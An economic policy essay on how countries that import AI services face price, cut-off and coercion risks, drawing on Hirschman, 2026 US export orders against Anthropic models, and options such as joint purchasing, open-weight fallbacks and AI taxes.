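Japan learned from the textile machines it imported. In 1929 Platt Brothers, the Oldham firm that had equipped many of Japan's early mills, paid the Toyoda family's company £100,000 for the rights to its automatic loom. By 1933 Japan exported more cotton cloth than Britain did.

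A business that rents AI by the token doesn't get a machine it can take apart. The table compares what different buyers would have kept if the supplier had stopped selling.

| Import | What the buyer paid for | What the buyer kept |
|---|---|---|
| British cloth | Each length of cloth | The cloth already bought |
| Looms and spindles | The machine, once | A working mill |
| Computers in the 1990s | The machine, once, and software licences | A working computer |
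| Frontier AI run by a foreign supplier | Each use or each month | The work already done |
| Open-weight AI on the buyer's own computers | The computers | A working model without updates |

Ownership also protects countries against price rises. Suppose one country spends 1% of GDP a year on machines that last five years, and another spends the same on a metered service. If prices double, the country using the service must immediately pay an extra 1% of GDP or halve its use. The country that owns machines can stop buying for a year and still have four fifths of them.

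Renting works better when the technology improves quickly. A firm that pays by use can move all its work to a better model on the day it comes out, while equipment bought last year may already have lost half its value. With AI prices falling by more than half each year, most businesses would have been foolish to buy equipment just to protect themselves from a price rise.

Metered services run by foreigners have also brought large gains. American and British companies built most of Mexico's railways, and customers paid for each shipment. John Coatsworth estimated in *Indispensable Railroads in a Backward Economy* (1979) that by 1910 moving the same freight without railways would have cost at least a quarter of Mexico's GDP. Later estimates are lower. The savings were large because Mexico had few navigable rivers and the alternative was carts and mules, so the companies could charge a lot and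 still leave shippers better off.

A foreign railway company couldn't take its track out of the country, and Mexico nationalised its railways in 1937, whereas an AI supplier can remotely cut off a customer on another continent. Undersea telegraph cables are closer to AI in this respect. Customers paid by the word, and British companies owned most of the network. On the first morning of its war with Germany in 1914, Britain cut Germany's cables to the outside world.

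### Replacing the exports that countries were using to catch up

Cheap computers and international data lines let companies in Bangalore write software for clients in New York and call centres in Manila answer their clients' phones. Falling IT prices improved India's and the Philippines' terms of trade and gave both countries new services to export.

AI can now do part of that work, so their position is more like that of India's cloth exporters than that of Australia's computer buyers. India lost its export market for cloth over about a century, while demand for writing and coding on freelance platforms fell within eight months of ChatGPT's release.

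The industrial growth that ruined weavers in the nineteenth century also created other work, because it raised demand for cotton, sugar and other crops that needed a great deal of labour. AI has raised demand for memory chips, copper and electrical equipment, but few people who lose call-centre jobs can move into producing them. The Philippines, for example, exports copper and nickel, but its mines employ only around 200,000 people, compared with 1.9 million in its outsourcing industry.

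## When does dependence on foreign AI weaken a country's bargaining position?

In 1938 Bulgaria sent 59% of its exports to Germany and bought 52% of its imports there, while Bulgaria's share of German trade was little more than 1%. The economist Albert Hirschman used figures like these in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) to explain how trade gives one country power over another. If the trade had stopped, Bulgaria would have lost far more than Germany, so only Germany could threaten to stop it. Economists paid the book almost no attention at the time, according to *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, but research on economic coercion now starts from it.

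Better terms of trade make a country more vulnerable to a threat to stop trading, because it would lose whatever it now gains from the trade. In the 1930s, German officials paid more than world prices for Balkan crops that had few other buyers, and the growers came to depend on German purchases.

Cheap AI can create the same dependence. In the software repair example, a firm in a rich country that loses its supplier gives up $156 in savings per job, while the supplier gives up at most $24. A firm in a poorer country would lose only $6.

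An AI supplier has little reason to carry out a threat to cut off access, because it would lose a paying customer. The supplier's government may have more reason, since it bears little of that loss and may want something other than money.

### What makes a threat effective

Hirschman studied trade between pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, studied networks, such as the one banks use to send payment messages. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join where most others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can shut others out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, EU rules led SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries banks' payment messages, to disconnect Iranian banks. The government can also collect information from the hub's traffic, which they call the panopticon effect.

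A company that hosts an AI model for customers can refuse their requests and read them. Anthropic keeps customer data for its Fable 5 model for 30 days to detect misuse, and an American court can order an American company to hand over its records. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids both risks.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that concentrated control over the inputs to a general-purpose technology (one that most of the economy uses and that keeps improving) tends to reinforce itself. This seems truer of chips than of models, because other companies have matched most frontier models within months.

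Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, turn the idea of coercion into a formal model. A dominant country demands something costly from a foreign firm or government, such as a higher price, a limit on imports or a political concession. It threatens to cut off several relationships if the target refuses. The target gives in only if

$$\text{cost of the demand}\;\le\;\text{value of keeping the relationships}-\text{value of the best alternative}$$

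The right-hand side is what the target would lose, so it limits how much the dominant country can ask for. Combining threats raises the limit. A government that wouldn't change a policy to keep AI access alone might change it to keep AI, chips and tariff-free exports together. Washington has already threatened tariffs in response to digital taxes.

Feenstra's correction for new products, applied in reverse, gives a rough size for the loss. Let $\omega$ be the share of a country's AI spending that goes to suppliers the dominant country can shut off, and let $\sigma$ again be the ease of switching. Losing those suppliers multiplies the effective price of AI by

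$$(1-\omega)^{-1/(\sigma-1)}$$

If the country keeps spending a share $s$ of its income on AI, the cut-off costs it roughly this fraction of its income:

$$\frac{s}{\sigma-1}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\omega}$$

The table applies this to a country that spends 1% of GDP on AI.

| Share of AI spending at risk | Effective price of AI after a cut-off, if switching is fairly easy ($\sigma=3$) | Loss if switching is fairly easy ($\sigma=3$) | Loss if switching is hard ($\sigma=1.5$) |
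|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times as high | 0.35% of GDP | 1.4% of GDP |
| 70% | 1.8 times | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 3.2 times | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| 99% | 10 times | 2.3% | 9.2% |

Reducing the share at risk from 99% to 90% halves the loss, however easy switching is. Reducing it from 70% to 61% cuts the loss by only about a fifth. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026) estimates that a dominant country's power grows disproportionately as it nears control of an input's whole supply. Countries could therefore gain much of their security by finding other sources for a few key inputs, with little damage to world trade.

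Switching is easier when the buyer has more time. A bank might need six months to move its AI customer service agents to another supplier, so $\sigma$ is close to its lowest value over a week. Firms could also go back to using staff, unless the staff have left or lost their skills.

The formula understates the danger for essential services, because it measures AI's importance by what the country spends on it. A hospital might pay very little for the AI that schedules its operations and still have to cancel them if the AI stops working.

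Even if a country would lose a lot without foreign AI, the supplier's government has leverage only if it can make the supplier restrict access. American law lets the Commerce Department restrict exports at short notice. Li (2026) reports in *AI's new gatekeepers* that Beijing also wants a say over who may use frontier models, so buying from Chinese companies would exchange one government's control for another's. Downloading an open-weight model avoids this problem, because no government can recall a copy already on the buyer's computers.

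### Who has cut off whom

| Date | Who decided | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI | Began blocking developers in China from its models | Chinese rivals offered free usage to customers who switched |
| January 2025 | US government | Issued limits on AI chip sales to most countries | A new administration withdrew them in May, before they took effect |
| July 2025 | Microsoft | Suspended the accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner | Microsoft restored them after about a week |
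| September 2025 | Anthropic | Barred companies majority-owned from China, wherever they operate | Anthropic gave up some sales |
| June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models | The department lifted the order after 18 days |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners | The government approved a broad launch in July |
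| November 2026 | US Commerce Department | Required licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Moonshot reportedly expects slower releases |

Nayara, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft, has about 8% of India's refining capacity. The EU sanctioned Nayara in July 2025, and a few days later Microsoft suspended its email and Teams accounts. According to Nayara, neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, before Microsoft restored the service.

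The case involved office software, but companies often buy AI through the same accounts. It also shows that a government's decisions can affect customers abroad even when it doesn't direct the supplier. Microsoft seems to have cut off service to a customer in India out of caution about EU law.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on Chinese customers were also the companies' own decisions. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that its rule against Chinese-owned firms would cost the company sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a few percent of its revenue that year. Anthropic mainly argued that Chinese law could force these firms to share data or help China's military. The rule also applies to Chinese-owned firms in places like Singapore or Germany, so some of a country's companies can lose access even if the country itself is not a target.

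### The chip rule that divided allies

The Biden administration issued the chip rule in its last days in office. As Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, the rule sorted countries into three groups. A small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under American arms embargoes faced the strictest, and all others faced limits on how much computing power they could import. Poland and Portugal were in this middle group, although both belong to the EU and NATO. The rule also governed where companies could store the weights of advanced models, the numbers a model needs to run.

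The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before companies had to comply, and negotiated with individual countries instead. This removed a formal limit but didn't necessarily help buyers. Under the rule a country knew what it could import, while in a negotiation the United States can ask for something in return. Leicht writes in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* that the United Arab Emirates' deal obliges it not to switch to Chinese technology.

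### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small group of cybersecurity partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow 2026) calls the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

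The US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed the reason for the order but accepted that it had to obey.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several older models, including a Chinese open-weight one, could find the same flaws. The motive for the order is still disputed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. Others connect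 the order to Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

Most customers probably lost little, because the models were three days old and Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models still worked. Firms that had adopted the new models quickly or needed exactly what they offered were the worst affected. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government, alleging that losing access had significantly harmed its business.

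The Anthropic order is better evidence about the supplier's government than about the harm of losing access to AI. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order stating that it did not create mandatory licensing for new models. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls now makes such requests hard to refuse.

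When access to Anthropic's models returned, American organizations got Mythos 5 first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give it to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was then still discussing with the government when foreign partners could use Mythos 5. Mythos is especially good at finding software flaws, so a European bank that has to wait for it may be running systems with the kinds of weaknesses that an American bank can already find and repair.

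The order hurt the United States because it also cut off American customers, but a future order could spare them if suppliers can separate foreign users from American ones. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has updated its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data. Cutting off only foreigners would do the United States less harm, so a threat to do it would be easier to believe.

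Foreign buyers also can't look up the rules, because the government didn't publish the framework for reviewing new models that it completed in August. In October it was still unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### How a rule aimed at China affects other buyers

Chinese companies have rented computers with Nvidia chips in other countries because American rules stop them from importing the best chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A data centre in Malaysia may therefore need American permission before it serves a Chinese customer.

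The Business Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). That implies a gap of about six months now. If Moonshot releases models at regular intervals, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to at least six.

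If Moonshot's open-weight models fall further behind American models, American suppliers can keep their prices high for longer, and a firm in Brazil or Poland that loses access to American AI has a worse alternative. The effect would be smaller if other Chinese companies, or open-weight developers elsewhere, kept up.

So far the United States has not restricted published open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the August framework explicitly doesn't restrict them after release, but that the government is still negotiating separately over the use of Chinese models.

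### A worse price, a worse condition or no access

Suppliers and governments have already cut off access and imposed worse conditions, but there is no clear case of a government using this leverage to make a country pay more for AI models.

The worse conditions include Anthropic's ownership rule, the Emirates' promise not to switch to Chinese technology, and foreign partners' longer wait for Mythos 5. None would show up in a country's measured terms of trade. A cut-off might not either, even if it more than tripled the effective price of AI.

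Chip exports are the closest example of political leverage setting a price. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. That December, Trump announced that the government would take 25% of Chinese sales of the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip. Chinese buyers pay more if the companies pass the charge on; otherwise it reduces the companies' profits. A similar charge on AI services would be easy to collect, because a few companies do most of the billing.

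### Why suppliers' governments hold back

A complete cut-off would also hurt American companies. The central estimate for the EU's AI bill was €23bn a year. If American companies receive 90% of that, they would lose about €21bn a year in revenue. By the formula above, the EU would lose between €26bn and €105bn of income a year, depending on how easily its firms could switch. The EU's loss would be larger, but the gap is much narrower than the one between Bulgaria and Germany.

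Smaller countries have less protection. The same estimate implies that the EU provides about 13% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue. Portugal, with about 1.5% of the EU's GDP, would provide about 0.2%, so losing Portuguese customers would barely reduce the companies' revenue.

Washington also wants foreign customers for reasons other than revenue. In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which promotes complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications. The government can support these deals with loans, guarantees, insurance and diplomacy. Leicht, an AI policy analyst who favours the programme, says it is meant to bring American companies lasting revenue, leave less room for future Chinese exports, and improve products as more people use them.

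Rivalry between the United States and China gives buyers more choice, but it also gives each side a reason to make leaving difficult. Leicht writes that America needs to export "lasting path dependency". In *The Future of AI Export Deals* he argues that data centres create the highest switching costs, because a buyer can't easily resell one or use it for something else. A supplier can raise those costs further by installing chips designed for its own models. Generous terms in such a deal may make the buyer more dependent, as Germany's high prices for Balkan crops did in the 1930s.

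Leicht also sees a limit to this strategy, because buyers that want control over their own AI will refuse deals that leave them too dependent. He suggests letting them run open-weight models on the equipment or take over part of it after a few years.

The United States also offers cooperation. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) describes Pax Silica, an American-led declaration in which 24 governments agreed to cooperate on secure AI supply chains. Kerry thinks the June order badly damaged such efforts. He was acting secretary of commerce in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies. Foreign customers looked for alternatives, and European courts later struck down two agreements on data transfers to the United States.

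Some governments reacted similarly to the Anthropic order. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry reports that 46 countries are funding about 135 projects to build their own AI, though many began before June. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits could increase Chinese companies' foreign sales.

There is little sign yet that customers left. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, which began on the day Fable 5 returned. That figure includes American customers, so Anthropic could still have lost some business abroad, but a large exodus would probably have been visible. Businesses need months and a good reason to change suppliers, whereas governments can announce a project in a week.

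Hirschman's *Beyond asymmetry* criticises his own 1945 argument for treating dependence as more stable than it is. A small country focuses on its dependence while the large country has many other concerns, so the small one may work harder to escape than the large one works to stop it. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant country can gain by committing itself to limits on coercion, because other countries are then more willing to join its network.

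### Importers that control something AI needs

Some AI-importing countries sell things that AI companies can't easily replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips use. By the earlier formula, a buyer that gets nearly all of an input from one country faces a very large loss.

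Using this power would damage the supplier's own economy, within weeks in the case of South Korea, which gets about half of its export revenue from chips. Allies depend on the United States for defence, which makes combined threats especially effective against them. American law also applies to some of their products. ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, including a light source made in California, and the Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019 under American pressure.

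China, which makes its own frontier models but wants American chips, has used its control over materials more openly. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and chipmaking equipment. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists. In October China announced strict licensing for goods containing its rare earths. By the end of that month, both governments had agreed to suspend these measures for a year.

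South Korea and the Netherlands could hurt American AI companies at least as badly, but neither has made a comparable threat. Their position helps them even without one, because an American official who considers cutting off South Korean users has to weigh the risk of losing South Korean memory chips. Most AI-importing countries don't sell anything that American AI companies need as much. Portugal or Kenya would have to rely on other suppliers, on open-weight models, or on American companies' wish to keep them as customers.

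## What can an importing country do to get better terms?

All AI-importing countries can influence what they pay for AI and what they earn with it, though few can threaten a supplier. Their governments can help exporters adopt AI, make suppliers easier to replace, bargain for access, or regulate and tax purchases. Some of these measures serve the same purpose, so a country that succeeds with one may not need to pay for another.

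### Help exporters adopt first

When exporters adopt AI, their extra sales help pay the foreign supplier. A government that wants to speed up adoption therefore has a reason to start with exporters, at least while displaced workers struggle to find other jobs.

Levy Yeyati's equations show how closely exporters must keep pace with local services to stop value added from falling. The table applies them to small increases in AI use, starting from no use.

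| Cost of agents relative to domestic labour | Brazil: extra tasks exporters must give agents, per task in local services | Mexico: the same |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.8 | No number is enough |
| 60% | 2.7 | No number is enough |

The Mexican results are probably too gloomy, because the model assumes that Mexican factories expand very little when their costs fall.

WTO rules bar most countries from paying goods producers on condition that they export, though no similar rule covers services. Governments can still help whole industries. Singapore's Productivity Solutions Grant, for example, pays smaller companies up to half the cost of approved software, including AI tools. Some of the money from such grants goes to firms that would have bought the software anyway. If that is true of seven in ten recipients and the grant covers half the cost, the government spends S$167 for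 every S$100 of extra purchases.

If every exporting country adopts AI, export prices fall faster, but a country that holds back faces the same lower prices without the lower costs. The worry about falling prices is more serious for India, which sells so much of the world's IT services that adoption by its own companies lowers the price.

### Make suppliers easier to replace

In the earlier bargaining example, a rival charging 20 and a switching cost of 10 held the supplier's price to 30. If the switching cost fell to 5, the price would fall to 25, even for customers who never switch.

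Contracts can lower the cost of switching AI suppliers by letting customers leave at short notice and take their data, instructions and records with them. The EU's Data Act already gives cloud customers some of these rights, and from January 2027 it bans switching charges. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht also recommends software that sits between a firm's own systems and the AI, so that the firm can replace the model without rebuilding everything around it. Firms that do this have to test a second model regularly and may lose a discount for buying everything from one supplier.

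Another alternative is to host an open-weight model domestically. A server that can run a large one costs several hundred thousand dollars. A $400,000 server spread over four years costs $100,000 a year before electricity and staff, as much as 19 of the software-repair agents from the earlier example. Most small firms would do better to rent from a local hosting company, which can keep the server in use by serving many customers.

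Leicht doubts that countries can rely on open-weight models. He considers them usually a generation behind the frontier, expects American companies to find it hard to earn money from models they give away, and warns that Chinese companies may stop publishing theirs once other countries depend on them. But buyers can keep the copies they have already downloaded, and a fallback can hold down prices even if it doesn't match the newest model. Those copies would protect buyers for a year or two after publishing stopped, and less well after that.

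### Buy together

Importing countries have more bargaining power as a group. An American supplier would lose about 13% of its revenue if it lost all its EU customers, but very little if it lost only those in Portugal. A group can also share the fixed cost of a credible alternative. Suppose adapting and hosting an open-weight model for public services costs €500m a year. That is more than Portugal's entire AI bill, about €350m under the earlier central estimate, but only 2% of the EU's €23bn.

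The best evidence comes from medicines. Pierre Dubois, Yassine Lefouili and Stéphane Straub compared drug purchases in seven low- and middle-income countries in *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries* (2021). Centralised public buyers paid much lower prices, but they saved less where few companies made the drug. Few companies make frontier AI, so its buyers should expect smaller discounts than buyers of common generic drugs.

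Joint purchasing can also be slow. The EU paid less than some other buyers for its first Covid vaccines but received them later than the United Kingdom or Israel. A delay of several months matters in AI, where a model can be out of date within a year. Governments can limit the delay by negotiating shared terms and letting each member place its own orders. They can pool only public sector purchases, because competition law restricts agreements between private firms on what they will pay.

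Leicht thinks a group of buyers that know exactly what they want would attract AI companies, which don't have enough staff to work out each country's needs.

### Should a country build its own model?

Leicht argues that countries other than the United States and China can't build frontier AI and shouldn't try. They lack the capital, energy, chips and specialists, as well as the revenue to pay for the next model. The most ambitious projects elsewhere aim for the computing capacity America had a year earlier. He doesn't expect a cheaper method to let them catch up, because searching for new methods also takes a lot of computing power.

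He worries most about a national model project that fails slowly. A government that has spent several hundred million on a model may keep waiting for it to catch up instead of negotiating imports. It may then protect the model by steering public contracts to it or burdening foreign rivals with rules. Domestic exporters that have to use the weaker model will lose customers to competitors with better ones. Aaronson (2025) takes a similar view of the funding in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, which lists commitments such as $40bn from Saudi Arabia and concludes that most countries can't match them.

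South Korea has one of the more serious projects to build national models. In August 2025 its government chose five teams, with a budget of about 530 billion won ($380m) and a target of 95% of the performance of the world's best models. In January 2026 it dropped two of them, including the internet company Naver, whose model used a component from China's Alibaba. The strongest remaining model, LG's K-EXAONE, scored 32 on a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, when the best American models scored about 50. It was still among the ten best open-weight models in the world. The project's public budget was less than two days of Anthropic's current revenue, though LG and the other companies also spent their own money.

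Supporters of national models can reply that a model can be worth its cost even if it isn't the best and has few users, because it limits what foreign suppliers can charge. Suppose a foreign supplier charges 82 for a task that a national model could do for 50, including extra checking and the cost of switching. The supplier can then charge no more than 50, which saves the country 32 on every task even if nobody switches. If a European fallback kept AI prices 5% lower than they would otherwise be, the EU would save about €1.2bn a year.

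Foreign open-weight models already provide competition for free, so a national model adds little today. It would become valuable if other countries stopped publishing theirs, which Leicht thinks could happen. His scepticism about open models therefore strengthens the case for a fallback. He accepts a version of that case, suggesting that European allies jointly keep a company like France's Mistral going in case America cuts them off. The remaining disagreement is mostly about politics, since he doubts that governments can fund such a company without forcing people to use its products.

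Serving neglected languages and public services is a weaker reason to train a national model, since a country can usually do this for much less money by adapting an existing open-weight model.

### Trade sites and energy for access

Leicht wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with AI companies. An agreement would cover the models the government uses itself and set minimum guarantees for private firms' contracts. Ordinary online terms offer little security, because the suppliers are young companies that often change their prices and products.

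The most useful guarantee may be a reserved share of computing capacity. A country can't stockpile AI as it can oil, so it has nothing to fall back on if a supplier runs short of chips and serves its domestic customers first. A government could also ask for advance notice before a supplier withdraws a model, and for the right to run essential services on computers inside the country.

In return, it can offer land, grid connections, cheap electricity, public data or minerals. OpenAI chose Norway for a data centre partly because of its hydropower. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours, so a discount of two cents per kilowatt-hour would cost the host country $17.5m a year. Other electricity users may also pay more if the grid is short of capacity. Public data, such as health records, is harder to price, and a country can't take it back after a company has trained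 a model on it.

Long fixed-price contracts are risky when prices are falling. If prices keep falling by about 55% a year, as they have recently, a buyer who fixed the price at 100 a year for three years would pay 300, while one who paid the market price would pay 100, 45 and 20, a total of 165. A contract can instead guarantee access for several years and tie the price to the supplier's public price list.

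A country could also ask for the lowest price the supplier charges anywhere, but this can discourage the supplier from offering discounts. An American law of 1990 entitled Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, to the best price that drug makers gave other buyers. This made discounts more expensive for drug makers to offer, and Fiona Scott Morton's *The Strategic Response by Pharmaceutical Firms to the Medicaid Most-Favored-Customer Rules* (1997) finds that the prices of branded drugs with generic competitors rose by about 4%. If Germany had such a clause with OpenAI, the company would have to offer its $5 Indian plan to Germans or stop offering it to Indians.

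Foreign investors have often lost bargaining power after building something they couldn't move. Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) describes how governments renegotiated with mining and oil companies in this position. Renegotiating works less well with AI suppliers, because a company that can't move its data centre can still switch off its model from abroad. A data centre is also hard to resell, so its owner has more to lose if the deal fails. The importing country should therefore try to get the supplier to pay for the building.

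A contract with a company doesn't bind its government, so no agreement with Anthropic would have overridden the American order of June 2026. Such a contract can at least require the supplier to return prepayments and pay for the move to another model. An agreement between governments may help more, but the Tech Prosperity Deal between the United Kingdom and the United States, which Leicht calls perhaps the closest to what he has in mind, has stalled.

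### Cap both fees or neither

Limiting only usage fees can leave importers worse off, because a supplier with market power raises its access fee instead. Similarly, Vladimir Mukharlyamov and Natasha Sarin found that after Congress limited what large American banks could charge shops for debit-card payments, the banks raised account fees and offered fewer free accounts.

Regulators have capped several charges together before, as when the EU limited both what phone companies charge each other for roaming and what they charge travellers. But an AI supplier can respond to a price cap by offering a slower or older model, whereas a minute of a phone call is the same product every year. A regulator would have to set the quality that suppliers must provide at the capped price, and update that standard every few months.

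Because several suppliers now compete, a fee cap would bring little benefit, and one set too low could drive suppliers out of a small country. A cap could also break a trade agreement. KPMG (2025) quotes a pledge by the United States and South Korea that American companies won't face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in digital rules, including rules on online platforms. Fee caps make more sense as a reserve power that a competition authority could use if suppliers merge or a rival collapses.

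### Pay to keep skills in use

In the earlier example, when bookkeepers lost some of their skills, a supplier with a share of 0.8 could raise its price from 82 to 102, but one with a share of 0.1 could raise it only from 19 to 21.5.

Having people do 5% of the tasks by hand might be enough to prevent the loss, though that figure is a guess. At the higher share, this would raise the average cost of a task from 82 to 82.9, far less than the price rise of 20 it would prevent. At the lower share, it would raise the cost from 19 to about 23, which is more than the price rise it would prevent. Keeping skills in use is therefore a bargain for a country with a dominant supplier, but on price alone it is poor value for one that already has good terms. Where a rival's offer already caps the price, easy switching can replace this measure.

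Another reason to keep the skills is that, in Levy Yeyati's model, people also get worse at the tasks that agents don't do as their skills fade. If agents do a quarter of Brazil's local-service tasks, with a supplier's share of 0.8 and a supplier cost of 10, this decline causes about three quarters of the harm to consumers, and more expensive AI causes the rest.

Firms ignore their effect on national skills, so governments have to step in. They can pay for apprenticeships, require trainees to pass exams without AI, or keep some public work in human hands. The US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars when satellite navigation made the skill seem unnecessary, but the Naval Academy brought the lessons back in 2015 in case the satellites failed. Those lessons took only a few hours, and keeping up a whole profession would cost far more. A government may also protect the wrong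 skills, so it makes sense to start with work that has to continue if foreign AI is cut off, such as hospital care and payments.

### Who pays a tax on AI

A tax on AI purchases can make the foreign supplier cut its price. With a tax at rate $t$, the bargained price becomes

$$P=\frac{\zeta\,C}{1+t}+(1-\zeta)\,c$$

where $C$ is still the domestic cost of the task, $c$ the supplier's cost and $\zeta$ the supplier's share. The buyer compares the price including tax with the cost of using people. If people cost 100 and the tax is 10%, the most a supplier could receive falls from 100 to about 91. The table shows the results when the supplier's own cost is 10.

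| Supplier's share | Price before the tax | Supplier receives after the tax | Tax per unit | Buyer pays | Part of the tax the supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 82 | 74.7 | 7.5 | 82.2 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 50.5 | 5.0 | 55.5 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 19 | 18.1 | 1.8 | 19.9 | 50% |
| 0 (full competition) | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 11 | 0% |

At a share of 0.8, the government collects 7.5 per unit while the buyer's cost rises only from 82 to 82.2. The price the country pays foreigners falls by 9%, so its terms of trade improve. With full competition, the supplier has no profit to give up and the buyer bears the whole tax.

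Rich countries' AI buyers seem closer to the bottom of the table, since the supplier's share in the software-repair example was at most 0.13. Real suppliers also may not bargain country by country. After the United Kingdom introduced a 2% tax on digital companies' revenue in 2020, Google added a 2% fee to its British advertising bills, and later did the same in other countries. Google has a lot of market power, so the bargaining formula would have predicted that it would absorb much of the tax.

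If AI suppliers keep a uniform world price, the tax would hurt poorer buyers most. A firm that gains $6 from the $24 software repair would lose $2.40 of that gain to a 10% tax and all of it to a 25% tax. Refunding the tax to exporters, as countries already do with value-added tax, would at least keep the tax from making their exports less competitive.

Governments have reasons other than the terms of trade to tax AI. They rely heavily on taxing wages and worry about paying for social programmes if AI replaces workers, Bloomberg Government reports in *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, call for research on taxes charged at the point of sale on each use of a model. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes an American proposal to tax AI companies on tokens or revenue. If such a tax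 covered sales abroad and suppliers passed it on, foreign customers would help to fund American jobs programmes.

### Retaliation and withdrawal

Canada's experience suggests why few importers will tax American AI. Its digital services tax was 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, and the parliamentary budget office expected it to raise C$7.2bn over five years. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later, Canada announced that it would drop it. Talks resumed, but on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%. India had abolished its own levy on online advertising that April.

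In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that taxes American digital services, and wrote that it would override existing trade deals (Binkley 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*). Britain's 2020 digital services tax was still in force at the time. A 10% tax on the EU's AI purchases would raise about €2.3bn a year, while the EU sells more than €500bn of goods to the United States, so even a small chance of such a tariff outweighs the revenue. However, Binkley reports that it was unclear how Trump would carry out the threat.

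Suppliers can also leave rather than accept a country's terms. When Canada passed a law in 2023 that required large platforms to pay news publishers, Google agreed to pay C$100m a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. An AI company would give up more by leaving a country than Meta did by dropping news, but it might still leave one that provides 0.2% of its revenue rather than set a precedent for larger ones.

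Recent American trade agreements write the restriction into law. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) sets out the texts of nine, with partners including Malaysia, Indonesia, Argentina and Taiwan. All nine rule out digital services taxes that "discriminate against U.S. companies in law or in fact". The words "in fact" matter for AI because even a tax that treats every supplier alike will fall mostly on American companies if they make most of the sales. The agreements don't specify whether that effect is enough to count as discrimination or whether the government must have intended it.

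General sales taxes seem safer. Malaysia's trade ministry says the country's agreement doesn't require it to abolish its service tax on digital services, according to another KPMG bulletin (2025). But Malaysia did agree to exempt American cloud and social media companies from a 6% levy on revenue that funds rural telecoms, as SoyaCincau reports. Malaysian cloud companies still have to pay the levy, which makes a local alternative harder to sustain.

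Other clauses restrict who a country may cooperate with. The United States may end its agreement with Guatemala if Guatemala signs a digital trade agreement with "certain countries", and Taiwan's agreement has a similar clause. These clauses could also discourage joint arrangements with China.

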